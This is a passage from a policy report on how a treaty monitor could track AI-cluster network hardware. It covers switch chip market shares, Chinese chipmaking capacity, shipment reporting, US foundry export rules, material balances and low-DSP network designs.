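Networks within racks complicate the count further. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack uses 18 NVSwitch chips for 72 accelerators, about three times as many per accelerator as the example cluster needs between racks. Broadcom also markets Tomahawk 6 for connecting accelerators within racks, and Converge Digest reports that one switch can join up to 512 of them. Carroll (2026), in *Crehan*, cites an estimate that links within racks need about ten times the bandwidth of links between racks. If the example cluster used a single tier of 102.4-terabit chips inside its racks, it would need another 5,120 chips, twice as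 many as its three-tier network between racks. A monitor that found 5,000 Tomahawk chips missing would therefore need to know the buyer's rack design to estimate the number of accelerators.

### Whose chips are in which switches

Published market shares mostly count revenue from finished switches. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) puts the data center Ethernet market at $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It gives Nvidia 21.5 percent and Arista, which builds switches around other companies' chips, 20.7 percent. Cisco's and HPE's shares can be calculated from their total revenue and the fraction that came from data centers. IDC does not give that fraction for Huawei, but Huawei's share would be only 9 percent even if all of its $895 million in revenue came from data centers.

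| Switch seller | Share of data center Ethernet revenue | Chips inside |
|---|---:|---|
| Nvidia | 21.5% | Nvidia Spectrum |
| Arista | 20.7% | Mostly Broadcom |
| Cisco | About 18% | Mostly Cisco Silicon One |
| HPE, including Juniper | About 3% | Largely Broadcom |
| Huawei | 0 to 9% | Mostly Huawei |
| All others | 28 to 37% | Mostly Broadcom, some Marvell |

Jander reports in *Broadcom Chip Advances Ethernet for AI* that Arista and Juniper were both adapting Tomahawk 6 for their AI switches. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco's Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* also lists Juniper as a Broadcom customer.

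The last row is the hardest to fill in. It includes contract manufacturers such as Celestica and Accton, which build switches to cloud companies' designs. IDC no longer discusses their sales, so Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, estimated them by assuming a steady market share. Because these manufacturers need bare chips, their main choices are Broadcom and Marvell. DIGITIMES's *展會觀察：COMPUTEX 2026 AI互連跨入多機櫃Fabric 光銅分工牽動三大晶片廠布局* (2026) says Broadcom sells Tomahawk 6 through such manufacturers.

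Marvell's switch chip business is much smaller than Broadcom's. Marvell sold just over $300 million of switch chips in its 2026 fiscal year and expected to sell more than $600 million in the next, according to The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped*. Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue in a single quarter. Accelerators accounted for 73 percent of it, which leaves about $4.5 billion for networking, including DSPs and lasers. If even 25 percent of that came from switch chips, Broadcom would earn more from them in one quarter than Marvell expects to in a year.

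If Broadcom supplied Arista and only half of the smallest possible "all others" group, its chips would be in switches that accounted for about 35 percent of the revenue. If it supplied Arista, HPE and all of the largest possible "all others" group, the figure would be 61 percent. Marvell's small sales suggest that the actual share is in the upper part of this range.

These percentages understate Broadcom's share of chips because Nvidia charges more for its Ethernet switches than its competitors do, according to TrendForce. If Nvidia charged 50 percent more for the same bandwidth, its share of total bandwidth would be about 15 percent instead of 21.5. A reasonable range for the share of chips, adjusted for bandwidth, is 35 to 65 percent for Broadcom and 15 to 22 percent for Nvidia.

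Even if Broadcom has only 35 percent of the market, Broadcom, Nvidia and Cisco together have 74 percent and contribute about 2,000 points to the HHI. The market is therefore highly concentrated by the Department of Justice's standard.

Quarterly shares vary too much for small differences to be meaningful. IDC (2025) gave Nvidia 25.9 percent for the second quarter of 2025 and called that the highest share in the market. In a 2026 article, however, IDC reported that Nvidia first took the lead in the first quarter of 2026, with a lower share.

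### Shares within AI clusters

Nvidia has a larger share of the networks that connect accelerators, known as back-end networks, because it also sells InfiniBand. Dell'Oro Group (2026), another research firm, ranks Celestica first in back-end Ethernet switch sales for the second quarter of 2026, closely followed by Nvidia, then Arista and Cisco. For 2025, it gives Celestica and Nvidia a combined share of 50 percent. It also says Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters.

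If Celestica and Nvidia each had 25 percent of Ethernet sales, and InfiniBand made up a third of all sales, Nvidia would have half the total revenue. But TrendForce says InfiniBand hardware costs about three times as much as Ethernet, so InfiniBand would account for only a seventh of the bandwidth. Nvidia's share of the bandwidth would be 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/4), or about 36 percent. Broadcom's would be 21 percent if it supplied only Celestica, and 64 percent if it supplied every Ethernet switch that Nvidia didn't make. Since Arista also uses Broadcom chips, the lower figure is almost certainly too low.

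Direct estimates of chip suppliers' market shares exist, but the good ones are not public. LightCounting's *Ethernet, InfiniBand and Optical Switches for Cloud Datacenters* (2024), sold to subscribers, has a chapter on chip suppliers called "Catching up with Broadcom." The Machine Behind AI, a website, puts Broadcom's share of cloud Ethernet switches at 70 to 90 percent. That is plausible if it counts only chips sold separately, but too high if it includes the chips that Nvidia and Cisco put in their own switches. Analysts also disagree on the size of the market. MarketPublishers' *Global Ethernet ASICs Market Research Report 2026* gives $4.9 billion for 2025, while GII gives $14.25 billion.

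Annual production is just as uncertain. *AI Networking* (Weckel, 2025) puts 2025 shipments at 110 to 120 million data center switch ports. At 32 to 64 ports per chip, that is 1.7 to 3.8 million chips, so the example cluster's 5,120 chips would be 0.1 to 0.3 percent of a year's supply.

Estimates for individual companies can be far off. Morgan converts Marvell's 20 million 400-gigabit ports into about 1.25 million switches, which implies 16 ports per switch. The chips he lists have at least 12.8 terabits per second of bandwidth, enough for 32 such ports, so there should be at most 625,000 switches. For accurate counts, a monitor would need production records from the companies and TSMC.

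### Chinese switch chips

Huawei already sells large quantities of network equipment for AI clusters. Converge Digest reports that Celestica, Huawei and Nvidia led back-end Ethernet sales in 2024. Some of Huawei's switches may have contained chips that TSMC made before American restrictions cut Huawei off in 2020, but newer chips have to come from SMIC's 7-nanometer process.

That process is good enough for a useful switch chip. Weckel's history of the industry matches 7-nanometer processes with 25.6-terabit chips, 5-nanometer with 51.2 and 3-nanometer with 102.4. Centec, a chip designer in Suzhou, has also announced chips with up to 25.6 terabits, but it has no factory of its own, so it too depends on a foundry.

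The example cluster would need 10,240 switch chips of 25.6 terabits each, arranged in two parallel networks that each give every accelerator 400 gigabits. If the switch chips were as large as the accelerators and half of them worked, they would take about 310 wafers, compared with 2,000 for the accelerators. The switches would also use more electricity and be harder to maintain, but a determined state could accept these drawbacks. TrendForce lists 400 gigabits as the main port speed for Alibaba's and Huawei's AI network designs, so Chinese operators have experience with slower networks.

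Catching up with the newest chips would be harder. Liu (2026) reports in *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development* that further gains depend on those two technologies. Marvell's T100 shows that both are difficult even with TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Morgan counted about 608 SerDes circuits in a photograph of the chip, although it needs only 512, and suggests that the extras are meant to replace defective ones. Alibaba plans to use its own 102.4-terabit chip in its next network design. Without access to a 3-nanometer foundry, it would probably have to combine several smaller chips in one package.

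Some foreign chips also reach China. The Next Platform reports that Chinese cloud companies tested a version of Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, though it also says the United States has imposed export controls on switch chips. Records from Broadcom and its distributors could help a monitor track these foreign chips, but not find a cluster built on Huawei chips, so switch chips are a poor chokepoint for China. A state without an advanced foundry would find it much harder to avoid the American suppliers.

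### What a monitor gains from the small number of chips

The world probably uses a few million data center switch chips a year, compared with more than 60 million modules and hundreds of millions of lasers. A database could record who bought each chip, which switch it went into and where that switch is, so the monitor would not have to rely on totals.

Inspectors could check the database by sampling. An operator might claim to have 10,000 switch chips at a declared site but have moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 44 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the operator has moved only 100 chips, enough for roughly 1,300 to 4,300 accelerators, inspectors would need to check about 450 for the same chance.

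Finding a particular switch chip would be fairly easy. It sits on the switch's main circuit board, and the builder can record which chip went into which switch. The switch's software communicates with the chip constantly, so future models could report a signed identification number. A dishonest operator could tamper with the software, but inspectors could open a few switches and check the chips.

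Chip orders may also give an early warning, because a switch's builder orders the chip before the customer accepts the finished switch (Sean 2026, *AI Cluster Networking, Explained*). Dell'Oro Group expects supply to limit sales for at least another year or two, so a new customer that wanted thousands of chips at short notice would attract attention.

The disadvantage of monitoring switch chips is that a cluster needs so few of them that they are easy to smuggle. One delivery van could carry the 1,536 chips for a two-tier version of the example cluster. A monitor that missed that shipment would miss the network for all 65,536 accelerators, whereas the cluster's lasers might fill several vans. Some network designs need even fewer switch chips because they replace part of the upper tiers with optical circuit switches, which contain none.

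### Why ordinary clouds make the records harder to read

According to Dell'Oro Group, sales of switches for AI back-end networks exceeded those for front-end networks, which connect ordinary servers and storage, for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. A large share of the market is therefore still outside AI clusters. Switch speed does not distinguish the two uses either. In January 2025, Converge Digest reported Dell'Oro's forecast that front-end networks would take more than 100 million ports at 800 gigabits or above over five years, and back-end networks at least twice as many. Both would use the same 51.2- and 102.4-terabit chips.

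At 64 ports per chip, 100 million ports over five years would require about 312,500 chips a year. The 5,120 chips in the example cluster would be 1.6 percent of a year's total. A cloud company could order them for an ordinary data center, install them in a hidden cluster and tell the monitor that they were connecting web servers. The order alone would not look strange, and inspectors would have to visit the data center to disprove the claim.

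Quantum and NVSwitch chips have fewer uses outside AI and supercomputing, so an unexplained order for them would be more suspicious. But Nvidia often sells them to its accelerator customers, so its sales records for them would add little to accelerator tracking. Broadcom's records are not fully independent of accelerator tracking either, since it designs accelerators for Google, OpenAI and Meta and sells networking products to some of them. Cisco's records would be more independent, but they cover less than a fifth of the Ethernet market.

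This overlap would not matter if a state made its own accelerators, but such a state could probably make its own switch chips too.

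## Collecting shipment records and checking that they add up

If a treaty required both the seller and the buyer to report every sale of DSPs, lasers, switch chips and modules, a state would need at least two companies to lie to hide a sale. This would make hiding sales harder because a company has less control over its customer's records than over its own. The monitor could also compare what each company received with what it shipped, scrapped or still had in stock, a check called a material balance.

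### What each company would report

The monitor would first register the companies, factories and part models that the treaty covers. Each company would then file regular reports:

| Who reports | What the report contains | What the monitor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers finished for each chip design, and where they went | The packaging company's receipts |
| Packaging and testing company | Working chips, rejects and serial range for each model | Wafers received |
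| Chip designer or laser maker | Model, quantity, serial range, buyer, delivery address and intended end user for each sale | The packaging company's output and the buyer's receipts |
| Distributor | Stock and every resale | Reports from both sides of each sale |
| Module assembler or switch builder | Which chips went into which unit, plus rejects, stock and sales | Chips received |
| Data center operator | Serial numbers received and the site where each unit is installed | Sellers' reports and inspections |

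For lasers, the reports would give wafer or batch numbers instead of serial numbers.

Serial numbers make false reports harder to maintain. Suppose a DSP designer reports selling chips 1 to 200,000 of one model to a distributor in Taiwan. The distributor reports reselling the first 150,000 to a module assembler in Thailand and keeping the next 30,000 in its warehouse. That leaves the last 20,000 unaccounted for, enough for about 3,300 accelerators at six modules each. If the reports gave only quantities, the distributor could hide the gap by overstating its stock and showing inspectors other chips of the same model. With serial numbers, it would have to show them the missing chips themselves.

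The monitor would work through the reports in this order:

1. Pair each seller's report with the buyer's by model, serial range and date, allowing a few weeks for goods in transit.
2. Calculate a material balance for each company and each part model.
3. Look for implausible buyers, such as a new company with no known data center.
4. Ask the companies involved to explain any gap or odd order, with shipping documents.
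5. Send inspectors to the warehouse, factory or data center if the explanation fails, and tell sellers to hold further orders from that buyer.

Most mismatches would come from clerical errors. If assemblers shipped 63 million modules a year in lots of 500, they would make 126,000 sales. Errors in 1 percent of the reports would produce 1,260 mismatches a year, or about 24 a week, which a small staff could probably resolve.

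To identify implausible buyers, the monitor could adapt a questionnaire that the US government wrote for chip foundries. It is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an export rule usually called the foundry due diligence rule. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions about a customer. Some are about the company, such as whether it lacks a website or claims to be large while its filings show few employees. Others are about the order, such as whether the quantity is out of proportion to the customer's size, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price or the money is coming from an unrelated company in a third country. A foundry has to investigate any "yes" before going ahead.

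Overpayment would be an especially useful warning sign for network parts, because a state building a hidden cluster could easily afford to pay double. But honest buyers also pay high prices during a shortage.

### The foundry as a reporting point

Six American companies (Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia, Cisco, Credo and MaxLinear) design most of the DSPs and fast switch chips used outside China. TSMC makes the newest switch chips for the first four and is also the main foundry for DSPs. A monitor could therefore use TSMC's records to check most of the production of both kinds of chip.

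The Bureau of Industry and Security used similar reasoning when it made foundries responsible for reporting. Only a few foundries can make advanced chips, and they can help verify the much larger number of designers and packaging companies they work with. Foundry records would also include chips that the designer never sells separately, such as the DSPs that Nvidia is reportedly developing for its own use. If a new company began designing DSPs, its orders would appear in the foundry's records before it sold any chips. The monitor would also need records from Samsung, which also offers advanced manufacturing.

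However, a foundry doesn't know which module assembler will buy a chip or which data center will get it. If another company tests the chips, the foundry may not know how many work. Suppose a wafer holds 640 DSPs and 90 percent of them work. The DSPs for 63 million modules would then take about 109,000 wafers. If the testing companies understated the yield by one percentage point, they could hide 700,000 working chips, more than the 393,216 in the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators. The monitor would need test results as well as wafer counts, and the designers' sales records to follow the chips after testing.

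TSMC's records can't replace the laser makers' records. EMLs and CW lasers come from indium phosphide fabs, most of which belong to the companies that sell the lasers, and no single foundry makes most of the supply. Foundry records would cover the silicon chip in a silicon photonics module. A monitor could use the number of these chips to estimate how many CW lasers an assembler needed, but it would learn nothing about EMLs.

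### How the American foundry rule works

The foundry due diligence rule took effect in January 2025, after chips that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo were found in Huawei accelerators. It was meant to stop customers from disguising AI chips as less powerful ones. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the rule's two main purposes are to get chips classified correctly and to give the government direct oversight of designers and packaging companies.

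Foundries had asked for more detailed guidance. Their contracts can prevent them from studying a customer's design files, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from those files. A customer could also order chips just below the limit and have another company combine several in one package. The bureau therefore based the rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to check.

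Any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or finer counts as an AI chip for data centers, and needs an export license, unless the foundry or packaging company can overcome that presumption. The 2025 rule offered three ways to do so:

- The chip's designer is on a government list of approved companies, or has a temporary status called "authorized."
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (a group that includes China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
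- A packaging company on a second approved list gives the same assurance.

The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying its area by the density the process allows. At 200 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of a 3-nanometer process, a DSP of 100 square millimeters would be counted as having 20 billion transistors and would pass. A switch chip of 800 square millimeters would be counted as having 160 billion, so its designer would have to be approved or authorized, or the foundry would need a license.

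The original list of 33 approved designers included Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia and Cisco. The 24 approved packaging companies included TSMC, Samsung and Fabrinet, which also assembles transceiver modules. A company that applies to join either list must keep records and accept visits from American officials. A treaty could give inspectors similar rights over the companies on its own register.

Foundries must report to the bureau every quarter, but only on chips they make for authorized designers. Each report includes the designer's name and address, the completed questionnaire, and the product names, model numbers and quantities sold. It does not have to include serial numbers or the data center that will receive the chips. The reports exclude approved designers, whom the bureau considers low-risk, so they leave out nearly all the DSPs and switch chips that a treaty monitor would want to count.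 Credo and MaxLinear were not on the original list of approved designers, so the reports might cover some of their chips. The bureau reserves the right to require reports on approved designers if they become a security concern.

A treaty would instead need the largest designers to report the most. It would also need faster reports. Under the American schedule, a chip sold on May 1 may not appear in a report until the end of August, and a builder could have installed it by then. Monthly reports would shorten the delay, and sellers could report very large orders as soon as they received them.

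### What changed in 2026

The rule was still in effect after the 2025 change of administration, according to a mid-2026 review by the law firm Miller Chevalier, unlike the broader AI Diffusion Rule issued the same month as this one. It is less clear how strictly the government enforced the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to make chipmakers carry out the checks.

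The rules for authorized status were due to tighten in April 2026. Designers would have had to apply for full approval, and would have kept authorized status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this change to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. The bureau expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

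In November, the US government closed two of the three routes that many foreign designers could use to show that a chip is not an AI chip (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies can no longer vouch for the transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a design into chips below the limit. The article also reports fears that Korean foundries and packaging companies will suffer, because smaller designers had relied on these routes.

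The change took effect on November 19, and companies can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Within a day, TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtains an American license, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Its staff must also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including when an order comes through a subsidiary in Taiwan, Japan, Europe or the United States. TSMC said it would comply with the new rules but declined to comment on market rumors.

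The November change affects DSPs as well as accelerators. Until then, a Chinese company could in principle have designed its own DSP and had TSMC make it without a license, because the chip would have had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Huawei was an exception because it faced separate restrictions. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process before November 19. That process would have been good enough for DSPs with 100-gigabit lanes. A Chinese designer now needs a license or a Chinese foundry, most likely SMIC.

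As a result, China will probably take longer to replace Marvell's and Broadcom's DSPs, which helps a treaty monitor because those companies' records will stay useful for longer. But any chips that China makes at SMIC instead of ordering from TSMC will be missing from TSMC's records, which China doesn't control, and the monitor will see SMIC's records only if the Chinese government agrees.

### How export rules classify the parts

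Export licenses already contain much of what a monitor would want to know, including the buyer and the intended use. But a seller needs a license only if the part's classification, destination or end user requires one, so the classification largely determines which records exist.

American rules classify accelerators by processing performance, under entry 3A090. The score is 2 times the number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operand. A DSP for a 1.6-terabit module that performed 34 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers would score 2 × 34 × 8 = 544. The accelerator controls adopted in October 2023 start at a score of 1,600. Switch chips do even less arithmetic than the DSP. Once an approved designer has vouched for these figures, neither chip should need a license as an accelerator, even though both are made with the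 advanced processes that trigger the foundry rule.

Other controls can still apply. Marvell describes all its products as dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications, and assigns each an export classification. Some products need a license for military users in China, Russia and Venezuela. Others have restricted encryption functions, and Marvell can ship these to most civilian customers but may need American authorization for certain government customers. A state could avoid both restrictions by buying through a company that appeared to be an ordinary cloud provider.

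Lasers come under a separate part of the American export control list. The controls on semiconductor lasers have traditionally focused on high output power, and a laser in a transceiver emits only a fraction of a watt, so most sales of these lasers probably need no license on technical grounds.

A monitor could not reconstruct the supply of network parts from existing license files, because many sales would have left no license file. Customs records would cover more shipments, but tariff codes are usually too broad to separate a fast DSP from other chips. The treaty would need its own list of parts, defined by features such as lane speed for DSPs and lasers, and total bandwidth for switch chips.

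Governments could encourage sellers of network parts to report their sales by offering them the same choice as the November rule. That rule requires licenses for accelerators going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American-owned companies there if the exporter files reports. Many sellers would probably rather report their sales than wait for licenses.

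### A material balance for modules

To calculate a material balance, the monitor adds a company's opening stock to the parts it received, then subtracts what it shipped, scrapped and had left at the end. The remainder is unaccounted for. An assembler's DSPs might look like this over a year:

| DSPs | Units |
|---|---:|
| Opening stock | 1,200,000 |
| Bought | 10,000,000 |
| Shipped inside modules | −9,300,000 |
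| Scrapped | −400,000 |
| Closing stock | −1,400,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **100,000** |

The missing 100,000 DSPs could connect about 16,700 accelerators, so the monitor would have good reason to ask about them. But the assembler could hide twice as many by reporting them as scrap. If 200,000 of the 400,000 chips reported as scrap were in working modules at a hidden cluster, the table would look the same. To prevent this, the monitor could require assemblers to keep rejected modules until inspectors had checked a sample and watched the rest being shredded.

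Industry-wide totals are much less useful. If 1 percent of the 63 million modules that Caixin Global forecasts for 2026 were unaccounted for, those 630,000 modules would be enough for 105,000 accelerators at six each. The forecast also appears to exclude the 400G modules that many Chinese clusters use, since it matches TrendForce's forecast for modules at 800G and above.

Ordinary business could easily produce a 1 percent gap. If assemblers scrapped 5 modules for every 100 they shipped, they would scrap about 3.2 million a year. If data center operators bought 2 percent extra as spares, they would have another 1.3 million on their shelves. If one month's output were in warehouses and on ships, that stock would be 5.25 million modules, and miscounting it by 12 percent would create the whole gap. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that the monitor would have to measure scrap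 and stock carefully before treating a 1 percent gap as suspicious.

Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and inspectors who visit while the plant is running.

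The monitor could do better by calculating a separate balance for each company. The modules for the example cluster are about 0.6 percent of the industry's 63 million, but they would be 13 percent of the output of a single assembler that ships 3 million a year. A state could avoid this by taking 0.6 percent of every assembler's output, but it would then need accomplices at all of them.

Repeating the balance every year would also make a steady diversion easier to detect. After four years, the total diverted would be four times the first year's amount, while the total error would only about double if the errors in different years are unrelated, because random errors partly cancel out. But a hidden cluster could finish many training runs in that time.

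### How much error the monitor could tolerate

The monitor can detect a cluster from totals only if the error is smaller than the cluster's share of annual supply. The table uses the earlier estimate of 1.7 to 3.8 million data center switch chips a year and assumes the builder buys everything within one year.

| Undeclared cluster | Modules | Share of 63 million | Switch chips | Share of annual supply |
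|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 accelerators, two tiers | 20,000 | 0.03% | 120 | 0.003 to 0.007% |
| 65,536 accelerators, two tiers | 262,144 | 0.4% | 1,536 | 0.04 to 0.09% |
| 65,536 accelerators, three tiers | 393,216 | 0.6% | 5,120 | 0.1 to 0.3% |

Shipment records need to be more accurate for switch chips than for modules. If 1 percent of switch chips were missing, that would be 17,000 to 38,000 chips, enough to connect about 220,000 to 1.6 million accelerators, depending on the network design.

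A database of individual switch chips would avoid this problem, because it would show which chips were missing and which company last reported having each one. Switch builders could also store every failed chip for inspectors to examine, since there would be only 17,000 to 38,000 of them if 1 percent failed each year.

Doing the same for 63 million modules would be more work but still realistic, since assemblers already give each module a serial number. It would be harder to get every buyer to confirm its receipts, including companies that buy only a few hundred modules for an office network. The monitor could exempt small orders, but a state could then split a large order into many small ones. It would need 100 orders of 200 modules each to connect 5,000 accelerators. The monitor could catch this by adding up each buyer's orders over a year, unless the state used a different shell company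 for each order.

### Keeping the records confidential

The reports would contain valuable commercial information. Marvell could use the DSP sales figures to work out which customers Broadcom was winning. Investors would like to know how many switch chips each cloud company had ordered for the next year. China and the United States would also learn a lot about each other's AI industries.

The monitor could reduce the risk by collecting less. It doesn't need chip designs, the files that foundries' contracts protect, and it needs prices only when investigating an unusual order. It could also give national governments only the results of its checks and keep the underlying records to itself.

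The monitor could also match reports without reading them. The seller and buyer would each run their record of a sale through a one-way function, which turns text into a short code that nobody can reverse. If the two records are identical, the codes will match, and the monitor learns that the companies agree without learning what they traded. Both companies would first have to add the same secret number to their records, because otherwise someone could guess likely serial numbers and try them until a code matched.

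This method would not expose two companies that had agreed on the same lie. It would also not be enough for a material balance, because the monitor needs to know how many parts each company received. Auditors bound to secrecy could check those totals at each company's offices.

Routinely sharing export license information with an international monitor, and through it with China, would probably also require new American legislation. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally has to keep this information confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

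### Who could demand the records

The United States has the widest reach. It can regulate the American chip designers directly and can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to answer surveys about their supply chains. It can also influence TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Advanced chipmaking depends on American software and equipment, so TSMC must comply or risk losing access to them.

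Taiwan can regulate TSMC without relying on American law. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its export rules with the foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States. Bringing Taiwan into a treaty is harder, because China would object to it joining as a state. An arrangement like the one used for nuclear safeguards could cover TSMC instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under an agreement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

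Japan's cooperation would matter most for lasers, since some of the largest makers are based there. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry can demand reports from exporters and inspect their premises under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Those powers are designed for exports, so Japan might need a new law to cover lasers sold to module assemblers within the country.

China could order Innolight, Eoptolink, Huawei and SMIC to report their shipments, but foreign governments could not easily get the records from these companies directly. China's 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty monitor would count as a court or law enforcement agency, but few Chinese companies would risk giving it data without their government's permission.

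Foreign governments would also doubt the records that China did provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes companies based in arms-embargoed countries from its approved lists because they could face pressure to give foundries false information. China would have similar doubts about American records. Records of sales between companies in rival countries, such as Marvell's DSP sales to Innolight, would therefore be the most credible, because each government could check the other's figures. If SMIC made DSPs for a Chinese assembler that supplied a Chinese data center, no foreign company would have a matching record.

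## Network designs that use fewer of the monitored parts

Even with complete records of modules, DSPs, lasers and switch chips, a monitor could miss a cluster that uses fewer of those parts. Most designs that use fewer are ordinary commercial products, which cloud companies buy to save power or money. When the whole industry moves to a new design, vendors announce it years ahead and a monitor can revise its list of parts, but a single state can switch sooner and with less publicity.

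The baseline is the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators, built with three tiers of switches and ordinary optics. It needs 5,120 switch chips and 393,216 modules, each with one DSP.

### Modules with half a DSP or none

A linear-drive module has no DSP. The switch chip and the network card already contain circuits that clean up electrical signals, and in this design they correct the distortion from the whole link, including the optical part. The module keeps its laser, modulator, photodetector and amplifiers. *Linear Pluggable Optics* (2026), an IEEE overview, also covers linear receive optics, which drops the DSP only for incoming signals. That module still contains a DSP chip, which would appear in a DSP designer's sales.

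Linear-drive modules are attractive because they use less power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, estimate that these modules would cut transceiver power in a large Nvidia cluster by 36 percent and total network power by 16 percent. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* describes a module that uses about 1 picojoule per bit, or 0.8 watts at full speed, while a conventional 800G module draws about 16 watts.

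Without a DSP in the link, noise from the electrical and optical parts adds up, so the builder has to match modules, switches and circuit boards carefully. Vallo expects linear-drive modules to take over some short links in controlled settings, and DSPs to remain essential for long links and for networks that mix equipment from many vendors. Faster lanes leave less room for error, and Aramideh, whom Gazettabyte interviewed about the Adtran module, called it a "question mark" whether linear-drive modules would work at 200 gigabits per lane. Marvell already sells amplifiers and laser drivers for such modules, so at least one large supplier expects them to work at that speed.

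It is hard to tell how many linear-drive modules were in use in 2026. Cignal AI predicted in a 2023 headline that they would remain a small fraction of the 800G market (*Press Releases*). They still have prominent supporters, including Arista's co-founder Andy Bechtolsheim, who argued in 2025 that they were a better choice than co-packaged optics (APNIC, *Co-Packaged Optics*, 2025).

If these modules became common, DSP sales would tell a monitor only the minimum number of modules made. An assembler that bought 10 million DSPs might have made 10 million modules or 12 million. The design also suits China unusually well, because advanced DSPs are the optical part that Chinese companies find hardest to replace, and linear drive works best at the slower lane speeds that a Chinese cluster would probably use. The Suzhou module maker that sells to Chinese internet companies has already developed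 half-DSP and no-DSP types.

### Co-packaged optics

Co-packaged optics move the modulators and photodetectors into small optical engines beside the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels millimeters instead of 15 to 30 centimeters, so it arrives clean enough to need no DSP. Lasers tolerate the heat next to a switch chip poorly, so they sit in removable modules at the front of the switch and send steady light to the engines through fibers.

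Reported energy savings from co-packaged optics range from 64 to 80 percent. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers in Nvidia's first co-packaged switch draw 4 to 5 watts per 800 gigabits, compared with 16 to 17 watts for a conventional module. Meta reported 5.4 watts for Broadcom's Bailly switch and 15 watts for a module. Nvidia advertises five times better power efficiency. Meta's figures deserve the most weight because Meta buys this equipment rather than selling it.

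Savings for a whole cluster are much smaller, since networking accounts for only about 9 percent of its power. Patel and colleagues calculate that co-packaged switches would cut a large cluster's total power by 2 percent, or by 4 percent if they also let the builder go from three network tiers to two. Total cost would fall by 3 to 7 percent. The lower power draw would therefore do little to help a state hide a cluster.

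Buyers also worry about repairs. A technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, but an optical engine is inside the switch, and its failure can affect more links. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reports encouraging early results. The cloud company Lambda measured the same throughput as with pluggable modules, 4 to 10 percent lower delay, and a median temperature of 36°C instead of 51°C. The announcement also repeats Nvidia's marketing figure of up to 15 times higher reliability, which is not one of the benchmark results. Nvidia promises 10 times higher reliability for its Ethernet version.

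Shipments in 2026 were small:

- **Nvidia** had begun sending its Ethernet version, Spectrum-X Photonics, to selected partners by July, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026). Lambda had put the InfiniBand version into production in June, as Lockwood notes in *Spectrum-X Photonics*, and announced in November that it connected more than 10,000 accelerators.
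- **Broadcom** was making limited shipments of the 51.2-terabit Bailly in July. StorageNewsletter's *Broadcom Shipping Tomahawk 6* carries the company's announcement that it was also shipping Davisson, which has twice the bandwidth. These were probably samples, since Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* still described them that way after a later industry conference.

The only unit count for Nvidia's switches is a rumor. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Drains Foxconn Entire CPO Rack Supply Ahead of Schedule* says that Foxconn, which assembles them, expected to ship more than 10,000 units in 2026 and then raised its estimate. If each had 144 ports at 800 gigabits, 10,000 units would replace 1.44 million modules, about 2 percent of the 63 million that Caixin Global expects the industry to ship. In March, TrendForce had put the share at 0.5 percent of modules in AI data centers.

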